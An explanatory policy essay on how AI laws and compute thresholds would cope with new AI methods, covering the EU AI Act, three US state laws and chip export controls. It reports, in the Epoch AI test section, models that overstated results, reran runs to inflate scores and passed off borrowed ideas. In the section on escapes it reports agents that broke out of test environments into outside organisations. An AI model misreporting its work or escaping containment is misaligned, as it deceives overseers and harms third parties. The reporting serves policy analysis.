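The most often cited evidence that these doubts are widespread is a survey in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. According to Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, about 76% of respondents said that "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human thought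 generally. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% were from companies, van der Weij notes. The question covered every current approach, although The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents the result as a judgment of language models.

The survey is weaker evidence for an approaching breakthrough than it may seem, because a respondent could believe both that scaling will fail and that nobody will find an alternative for thirty years. It also asked about AGI, but a breakthrough could matter for the law without leading to AGI. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that an Anthropic model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, so current methods can already produce capabilities that worry governments, even if they never lead to AGI. The field has also moved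 quickly since the survey. By Anthropic's account, in early 2025 its models could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year later they could complete twelve-hour tasks.

The companies that build these models mostly expect current methods to keep working. Anthropic considers it unlikely that progress will stall and need a replacement for the transformer to resume, because no ability it can measure has stopped improving yet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies have a commercial interest in this view, as LeCun has in his, but the companies also have internal results that academics don't see.

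But the companies' view doesn't make a change of method unlikely. If current models become good enough to do AI research, they may discover the new method themselves.

### Whether AI makes a breakthrough more likely

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the most direct test of this possibility, and the results are the least encouraging for the companies. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique and compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had not seen the human researchers' paper. Each received a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of chip time, with no internet access.

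Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% when compared at equal training time, because its technique slowed training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model claimed it did. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and their transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate their results. Both also presented borrowed ideas as new in their write-ups. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also failed to match the human result, even though they had probably seen the human paper during training.

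The design's strengths are that the goal was known to be achievable, since people had achieved it, and that the researchers checked the scores instead of accepting the models' reports. But it covers only one problem and one budget, and it can't show what many agents could do under the direction of a company's own scientists. The human method was also good but ordinary research, not an advance on the scale of the transformer. Failure at this level is fairly strong evidence that those two models could not have made a conceptual breakthrough alone in the autumn of 2026. It is weaker evidence about their successors, and each repeat of the test would need a new problem, because later models will have been trained on the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that skills useful in AI research are becoming harder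 to measure.

Anthropic's own experiments had more favourable results. When it asked its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI system, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The models had a fixed goal and a clear score, so the result is evidence of skill at optimisation but not at choosing what to work on. Anthropic also cautions that the figure depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was.

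Another Anthropic experiment came closer to invention. A team of AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring system, and the result did not carry over well to full-sized models. This last weakness is serious because models in the Epoch AI test raised their scores without finding anything useful.

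Anthropic also examined 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had models suggest the next step. A judge model rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. This suggests that good researchers were still well ahead at knowing when to abandon an approach, which matters a great deal in the search for new ideas.

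Evidence from daily work is plentiful but harder to interpret. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, a figure the company thinks is somewhat too high. OpenAI reports that by August its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its research staff worked. Each researcher was also running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI also had more chips by then, so AI doesn't explain the whole increase. People intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

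None of these figures measures how fast AI is improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the part of the argument that links the speed-up to AI.

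*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve because developers use more training compute and because methods get better. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress and compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods requires both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase in that pace takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because improvements get harder to find. Her calculation depends on the assumed proportions and on the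 doubling itself.

Few people predicted even the current speed-up in AI R&D. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Faster progress can catch regulators unprepared, just as a new method can.

Faster research need not mean more breakthroughs. If breakthroughs also came twice as often, the rough 63% chance of one within five years would rise to 86%, but nobody has evidence that they would. In an essay co-written by Jack Clark, Anthropic says that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the work its models do best. Clark argued in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI can already automate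 a major part of AI research, but in a reply to a reader he accepted that the evidence is thin that AI can produce insights that change a whole field.

Compute may also limit what automated researchers can discover. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes tests in which AI agents beat people on simple tasks with small budgets but fell behind as budgets grew and the problems got harder. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the benefits of the most valuable ideas appear only at large scale, even a thousand AI researchers would have to wait for big training runs, in data centres that governments already know how to find, to learn which of their ideas worked.

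## Which parts of present AI laws depend on present methods

A new method would disrupt some clauses of present AI laws but not others, sometimes within a single article. Each clause has to keep working after four types of breakthrough: (a) the same ability from much less compute, (b) ability that comes more from use than from training, (c) systems that keep learning, and (d) powerful AI without specialised chips or large laboratories.

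### The European definitions

The AI Act's general definition of AI would survive all four. Article 3 describes a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. It doesn't mention neural networks or computation, and it includes systems that adapt after release, which comes close to describing type (c). The Act's bans, for example on social scoring, and its rules for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications rely on this definition, so they would still apply to AI built in a way nobody has yet thought of.

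The rules for high-risk uses partly allow for continual learning. A provider must normally reassess a system after a substantial modification, but under Article 43 a change that the system learns in use doesn't count as one if the provider planned for it and described it at the start. This would work for a system that adjusts itself within known limits, but it would help little with one that learns skills its provider didn't foresee.

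The definition of a "general-purpose AI model" is also mostly about function. Such a model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Training on large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale", the technique behind pretraining, appears only as an example. But the definition does depend on there being a model, a separate thing that one company can put on the market and others can build into products. Under type (b), much of the ability might lie in the software around the model. Under type (c), each customer's copy might develop into something different, and the Act leaves unclear when a copy becomes a new model.

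Caputo complained that the definition left it unclear whether GPT-2 or GPT-3, OpenAI's models of 2019 and 2020, would qualify. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 have since added an indicative criterion, under which a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the compute threshold, and GPT-2's was far below it.

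That made the definition usable but tied it to present methods. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A type (a) breakthrough would put general models below that threshold. LeCun's world models might not produce any of the named outputs if they instead produced forecasts of physical events or instructions to a robot. The guidelines allow for exceptions in both directions, so the law still covers a truly general model below 10^23, though its developer has less reason to realise this and officials have less reason to check.

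The guidelines depend on current methods in two other ways. They count a model's lifecycle from the start of its "large pre-training run", which a system that learned mainly from experience might not have. And a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a technique needing little compute could turn a harmless model into a dangerous one, whoever applied it would usually have no duties under this part of the Act.

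### Routes to "systemic risk"

The heaviest duties apply to models that Article 51 classifies as having systemic risk. A model qualifies if suitable tests show high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A model that crosses the 10^25 threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model lacks those capabilities.

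A type (a) breakthrough would defeat the presumption completely, and a type (b) breakthrough would defeat it partly. The Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, and an explanatory recital includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so the recent shift toward post-training does not take a model out of the count. But Caputo thinks officials could include compute spent on answering questions only by interpreting the Act's wording very broadly.

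The threshold also depends on the type of arithmetic used, because it counts floating-point operations. If developers learned to train large models in whole-number arithmetic, or on analogue chips that calculate with voltages, the official count might be close to zero. This is speculative, but the American state laws cover whole-number arithmetic by counting "integer or floating-point operations".

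If the presumption failed, both routes in Article 51 would remain. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for designation. Three measure the model's size by its parameters, data and training compute. Two concern what the model can do, including its autonomy and the tools it can use, so they partly cover type (b). The last two measure its reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A type (a) discovery would make the size criteria misleading but would not affect the other four.

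Caputo doubts that this flexibility would help much in practice. Compute is the only clear cutoff, and the other routes work mainly because officials can watch a handful of known companies. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has 145 staff, 38 of whom work on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). After a type (d) breakthrough, the Commission could still designate any model it liked, but it might first have to find the model among hundreds of developers it had never heard of.

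The duties themselves, such as testing the model and reducing systemic risks, are broad enough to still apply when methods change. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington research institute, explains that legislators left out the details because the technology was so new, and relied on a code of practice to supply them. Only type (c) causes serious problems, because an evaluation describes the model as it was on the day of the test.

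### Three American states with the same trigger

Nearly everything in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, depends on a threshold for training compute. The law defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. This wording closely follows a 2023 European Parliament draft.

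The duties behind this trigger hardly depend on method, and officials could apply them to a system of any design. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcome, as a single incident that kills or badly injures over 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion. To count, the incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping control. Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks, including those from using a model inside the company. They must also send the state a summary of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months.

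But the duties cover only frontier models. If a type (a) breakthrough let a developer produce an equally dangerous model with 10^24 operations, the developer would owe none of these duties for that model, even if it were the largest company in the industry. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require them to.

Type (c) would cause problems even if the trigger held. The compute total covers changes that "the developer applies", so it may leave out what a model learns at a customer's site. Developers must publish a report when they release a new or "substantially modified" model, but it is hard to say when a system that changes a little every day counts as either. The security provisions protect "model weights", so they might not cover a separate memory that the system filled as it worked, even if that memory held most of its valuable skills.

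The strictest duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue threshold does not depend on how the AI works, but it is based on the assumption that dangerous AI comes from rich companies. A type (d) breakthrough would make that assumption false. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. They also told the state's technology department to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

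The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, included a provision that named a specific technique, but the state later dropped that provision. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the main trigger combined 10^26 operations with $100 million in compute costs. CSIS reports that a second trigger covered models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, if the compute cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators added this trigger because of DeepSeek's R1, and points out that it would not have covered small, powerful models made in other ways. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, so the trigger might not have covered R1 either.

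The governor signed the law in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and on 27 March 2026 signed amendments that removed the reference to distillation. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the final trigger is the same as California's, including the $500 million threshold for large developers. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which followed in July 2026, repeats California's definitions almost word for word. It adds a yearly audit by an independent firm and requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The audit would suit any technology, because the auditor checks whether a company has met the law's requirements, including following its own published plan. But the auditing and planning duties do not begin until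 January 2028, and they depend on the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. A shared standard is convenient for companies, but it also means that one type (a) discovery would defeat all three triggers at once. Even if New York had kept its cost threshold and California its operations count, such a discovery would have weakened both, because training with less compute lowers both figures. Protecting against it would require a different kind of trigger, and none of the three states has one that works without the compute count.

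### Export controls on chips

US controls on chip exports regulate the hardware used to build AI rather than AI itself. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required a licence to sell chips above certain performance limits to China. No discovery about AI could change which chips exceed those limits. But the controls are meant to keep China from building the most capable AI, and they serve that purpose only while building it takes large numbers of advanced chips. A breakthrough that ended that need would remove most of the controls' effect.

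The 2022 rule reflected the view that large training runs need chips that are fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so it applied only to chips that were fast at both. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the arithmetic speed but had slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and adapted its software to the slower connections. In October 2023 the department stopped using connection speed as a condition.

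Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much slower at arithmetic but could move data in and out of memory quickly, which suits it to running models after training. Reasoning models made that more valuable. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, then agreed in the summer to grant some licences. This was the second time in three years that a change in how people built or used AI had made the government's measure of a dangerous chip look wrong. Officials could correct the measure fairly quickly because it was in a regulation rather than a statute.

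Such a correction would not be enough after a large type (a) breakthrough. If reaching frontier ability took a hundredth as many chips, China could probably do it with chips it already owned or made. The United States might still lead by using the same method with more chips, but export controls could no longer hold a rival below any particular level of ability. A type (d) breakthrough would make the controls almost irrelevant.

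The government has also tried controlling models directly. Caputo describes a rule of January 2025 that divided the world into three groups of countries, limited most countries to 50,000 advanced chips a year unless buyers met security conditions, and banned exports of closed model weights to adversaries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the administration issued an export control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. An order about particular models works regardless of how the developer built them, provided officials know the models exist.

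### Clause by clause

| Provision | What it assumes | What defeats it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: "AI system" | A machine infers outputs from inputs | None of the four | Bans and rules for high-risk uses |
| EU: "general-purpose AI model" | A distinct model holds the ability | (c), and (b) in part | A test of how general the model is |
| EU guidelines: 10^23 and named outputs | General ability needs a large training run and produces language, images or video | (a), or a system with other outputs | The definition in the Act |
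| EU: presumption at 10^25 | Training compute tracks ability | (a), and (b) in part | Capability tests and designation |
| EU: designation under Annex XIII | Officials know which models to examine | (d), in practice | The legal power, and four criteria unrelated to size |
| EU: evaluation duty | The model stays as it was when tested | (c) | Risk reduction, security, incident reports |
| California, New York, Illinois: 10^26 | Training compute tracks danger | (a), and (b) in part | Very little until the law changes |
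| Same states: $500 million revenue | Only rich companies build dangerous AI | (d) | Lighter duties, for any developer above 10^26 |
| US chip export controls | Frontier AI needs many advanced chips | (a) and (d) | Control of the chips, with less effect on AI |

The European Act is better protected than the state laws because it has alternatives to its compute threshold. Both are most exposed to type (a) change, which has been happening gradually all along, so legislators have less excuse for failing to anticipate it.

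### How the AI Act came by its definitions

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI as software developed with one or more techniques listed in an annex: machine learning (including deep learning), systems based on logic and stored knowledge, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The Commission could add techniques to the list without going back to the legislature, so the drafters had clearly considered that methods might change. Critics at the time usually objected that the list was too broad, since ordinary statistical software might have counted as AI.

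A developer's obligations depended on the system's intended purpose. Software for marking exams, judging creditworthiness or handling asylum claims was high-risk, while software for recommending films was not. This approach was sensible for products with one job, and it made few assumptions about technology. But it did not make clear how to classify a model that could do all of these jobs and whose developer had not chosen any of them.

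OpenAI had already been selling access to such a model, GPT-3, since 2020. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, circulated a text that mentioned general-purpose systems mainly to exclude them. France, which held the presidency next, moved toward regulating them. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared. That position would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, with the details to follow, and it dropped statistical methods from the definition of AI.

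After ChatGPT's release, the regulation of general-purpose models went from a side issue to the main one. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on developers of foundation models. It also replaced the list of techniques that defined AI with a definition based on one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. That autumn France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. CSIS reports that member states had been reluctant from the start, and that the compute threshold in the American executive order of October 2023 became a benchmark for the European negotiators. The deal reached in December 2023 set basic duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk, which a model is presumed to have if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

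The final Act therefore defines AI by what it does, as the Parliament wanted, which removed one dependence on present methods. But the same revision added another, because the Act now presumes which models are most dangerous based on how much computation was used to train them.

### Did the law fail or adapt?

This history doesn't fit very well with the argument it is often cited to support, that regulation can't keep up with AI. The 2021 proposal's list of techniques was the part most obviously tied to the technology of its day, but it would easily have covered ChatGPT, which was a product of deep learning. The focus on intended uses was the part that failed, and critics of compute thresholds now recommend that approach as more durable. The trouble came from a new way of using AI rather than a new method, since the transformer was already four years old when the Commission published its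 proposal.

Negotiators agreed on a new chapter about a year after ChatGPT appeared, which is fast for a law covering 27 countries. The duties began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT, and the Commission could not impose fines under them until August 2026. Reasoning models had arrived and spread through the industry in the meantime.

The legislators were also lucky that ChatGPT appeared while they were still negotiating the bill. They were already meeting, so they only had to agree among themselves to change the bill. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, the Commission would have had to propose an amendment and take it through the Parliament and Council. The legislators did adapt the bill, but a future breakthrough is unlikely to come when the law is so easy to change.

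Some scholars think the Act's drafters designed it to change. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes it as a space for constant experiment and "regulatory learning", and argues that this makes its rules less stable. AI agents have been the first test of the Act since its adoption. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, said in June 2026 that the Act needed no update for agents because it is technology-neutral and already covers them. But the Commission's own help pages on the Act describe its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage".

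### Escapes from the laboratory

A few weeks after Virkkunen's remark, agents exposed a gap in a part of the Act unrelated to compute. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its models gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The Commission's power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August.

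Whether it can use that power here depends on the Act's exemption for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. When legislators wrote these clauses, they had in mind risks that began with release, and a model under test was unlikely to harm anyone outside the lab.

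According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office decided that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent the companies formal requests for information. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question is whether developers run models in environments that the models can't break out of. The European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human work.

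Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that lawyers disagree with the Commission about the reach of the EU AI Act. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces further remarks in which he said that the Act's drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests, and that it was a stretch to call an escaped agent "put into service". An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

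The text supports arguments on both sides. Article 2(8) denies the exemption to "testing in real world conditions", but these break-ins may not qualify, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose and nobody intended them. The Commission may have a stronger basis in Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks that stem from "development" as well as from release and use. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission was still studying the companies' replies.

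Even if the official's position prevailed, a company could test a dangerous model carelessly for months, and the Act would apply only once the model had escaped and done damage in Europe. Companies also use models internally for real work before they release them, if they release them at all. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, and considers it an open question whether the Act covers such use.

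None of this required a conceptual breakthrough. The models were familiar large neural networks, and regulators were already watching the companies. But developers had changed their practices, giving much more capable agents more freedom, earlier, and inside their own companies. California's legislators had anticipated some of this by including internal use in SB 53. But the law's reporting duty covers loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably have gone unreported unless the model had also deceived its developer.

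## What better methods do to a limit on training compute

California's limit of 10^26 operations stays the same until the legislature changes it, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today may be matched in a few years by one that takes a tenth as many, and the law would not cover the newer model.

### From a data centre to a single chip

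Suppose that some dangerous ability takes C₀ operations of training today, and that methods become r times as efficient every year. After t years the same ability takes

C = C₀ / r^t

operations. A conceptual breakthrough that cuts the need by a further factor of B changes this to

C = C₀ / (B × r^t)

and solving for t gives the time until the need falls to any chosen level C:

t = ln(C₀ / (B × C)) / ln r

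Published estimates of r, the factor by which the training compute needed for a given ability falls each year, range from 3 to 60, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. If an ability needs 10^26 operations today, it would need only 10^25, the European threshold, in about 2.1 years if r is 3, or about seven months if r is 60.

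Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A chip that performs 10^14 operations a second can do about 2.6 × 10^20 in 30 days, or about 1/390,000 of 10^26. The table gives the waiting times, including those for an intermediate rate of 16.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (r) | Need falls from 10^26 to 10^25 | One chip can do it in 30 days | One chip, after a breakthrough with B = 100 |
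|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 11.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 16 | 10 months | 4.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 3.1 years | 2.0 years |

A hundredfold breakthrough would immediately cut the compute needed from 10^26 to 10^24, below both the American and the European thresholds. It would bring later dates forward by ln B / ln r, which is 4.2 years if r is 3 but only 1.1 years if r is 60. So the faster ordinary progress is, the less time a breakthrough saves. At the highest rate, a fixed threshold would fail quickly even without a breakthrough, because small improvements would add up to a hundredfold gain about every 13 months.

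The single chip is an extreme case. A small company with a thousand such chips would reach the same point in about 5.4 years at the low rate, or a year and a half at the high rate. It would take less time if chips also became faster.

The formula also assumes, probably wrongly, that r stays constant and that the need for compute can fall without limit. By the rules of thumb for dividing compute between a model's size and its data, 2.6 × 10^20 operations suit a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2. Nobody knows whether an expert's knowledge of virology, say, would fit into a model that small. The formula also assumes that whoever wants to build the model knows the best methods, but companies keep many of theirs secret.

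The assumption most likely to be wrong is that a new method helps small training runs as much as large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, so an r measured on big models may greatly overstate the gains for someone with one chip. I put more weight on the first column of the table than on the others because it covers only a factor of ten.

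### Why the estimates differ so much

The low figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023, measuring how well each model predicted standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, which makes r roughly 2.8. Their 95% interval for the halving time, five to fourteen months, corresponds to an r from 5.3 down to 1.8.

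The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that combines many tests of practical ability. For each level of ability, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and drew a line through them. The slopes had a weighted average of 60× per year and a median of 16×, so the estimate depends heavily on how one combines a small number of lines.

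Most of the gap probably comes from what each measured. Ho and colleagues studied pretraining. The models Scher studied also benefited from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which can improve test scores a lot with little compute. Many small recent models were also trained on the answers of larger ones, and the small model's total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. Developers may also train on material that resembles the tests. If they do, a small model can match a large one's score without matching it at much else.

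DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, did better on most tests with about a seventh of that, which works out to an r of 3. The true rate must have been higher, because DeepSeek-V3 was a good deal better than GPT-4, and a model that only matched GPT-4 would have needed less compute.

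The rate that matters to a legislator depends on which developers the law is meant to cover. Developers who can copy from stronger models progress at roughly Scher's rate, while those who have to start from nothing progress more slowly.

### Buying ability after training

A developer can also stay under a compute threshold without any cheaper way to train. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what happens if developers spend more compute on running a model instead. Earlier research suggested that ten times as much inference compute often improves results about as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb, with each quantity counted in powers of ten:

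effective scale = pretraining + 0.7 × extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with nearly 10^27, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Evading a limit by a smaller margin takes a much smaller increase in inference compute. By the same rule, a model trained with 10^25 operations needs only about 27 times the usual amount to match one trained with 10^26.

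The rule does not hold everywhere. Extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or where a person would need a long time to think. Many techniques also reach a plateau beyond which more computation adds nothing. But Ord notes that developers were raising those plateaus quickly. OpenAI, for example, showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. He thought the company's research assistant, which ran on o3, might already outperform a system pretrained with 10^26 operations while remaining below that threshold.

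The extra inference compute this route requires gives society some protection. If each task takes a hundred times as much, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, so a newly trained model cannot spread through the economy as fast. Stolen or freely published weights are also worth less, because whoever runs them still has to pay for the computation. This expense hinders mass use, but it is much less of an obstacle to someone who needs the answer to a single question and can afford to spend 100,000 times the normal amount on it.

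Legislators could try adding inference to the total. Ord objects that thresholds were meant to identify dangerous models, whereas a total that included inference would depend on what each customer did with the model. He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. He admits that this would be more complicated and harder to apply, and someone would have to decide how much reasoning counts as long.

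Developers can also use inference during training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind described in 2017. It began with a network that suggested moves by something like intuition. A search program consulted that network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which made it a much stronger but slower player. This slower player played 25,000 games against itself, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves it had chosen. The improved network made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated. If a similar cycle worked for general abilities, Ord thinks it could amount to a form of recursive self-improvement. Whether the compute it used would count toward a legal threshold depends on how the law defines the total. The European total includes the generation of synthetic data, while California's definition mentions only the training run and later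 modifications.

### Copying a stronger model

Distillation can take very little compute. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a freely available model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions and the reasoning a Google model had produced for them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

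Qwen2.5 took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, judging by its size and the 18 trillion tokens of its training text, and the 26 minutes of further training added almost nothing. The finished model therefore stayed well under every threshold in force, although in one field it reasoned about as well as a leading model from a few months before. The field was narrow and the base model was already strong, so this doesn't prove that general ability is as easy to copy. The method also required a stronger model to learn from, and a law could cover the company that built that model without covering whoever trained the new one.

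### Training across many sites

Spreading a training run over many places does not take it below a threshold, but it does make the run harder to detect.

Ordinary training requires the chips to exchange results after every step, which is why developers put them in one building. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard and colleagues, 2023), each site trained its own copy of the model for about 500 steps, then sent the others its accumulated changes, and all the sites continued from an average. With eight groups of chips, this worked as well as the ordinary method with 500 times less communication. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the technique to train a model of 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, with chips on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold.

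Barnett considers several ways to enforce an international agreement that banned training above a set limit. Governments could restrict the memory of unmonitored computing clusters, or lower the size at which monitoring starts. Internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of a distributed training run, though a competent developer might disguise them. Each year, more efficient methods reduce the size of the clusters that inspectors have to find, and finding smaller clusters requires a more intrusive search.

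### The Claude models below 10^26

Until the end of 2026, much of this was a forecast. The leading companies kept their training compute secret, and outsiders generally assumed that the best models were far above every legal threshold. On 4 December, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, some with far fewer. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI ability, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. McCandlish said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up further as AI took over more of the research, even if training runs grew little.

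Some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 needed less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates xAI used for Grok 4 a year earlier. This is the gradual kind of type (a) change, and it has already taken some leading models out of California's definition of a frontier model.

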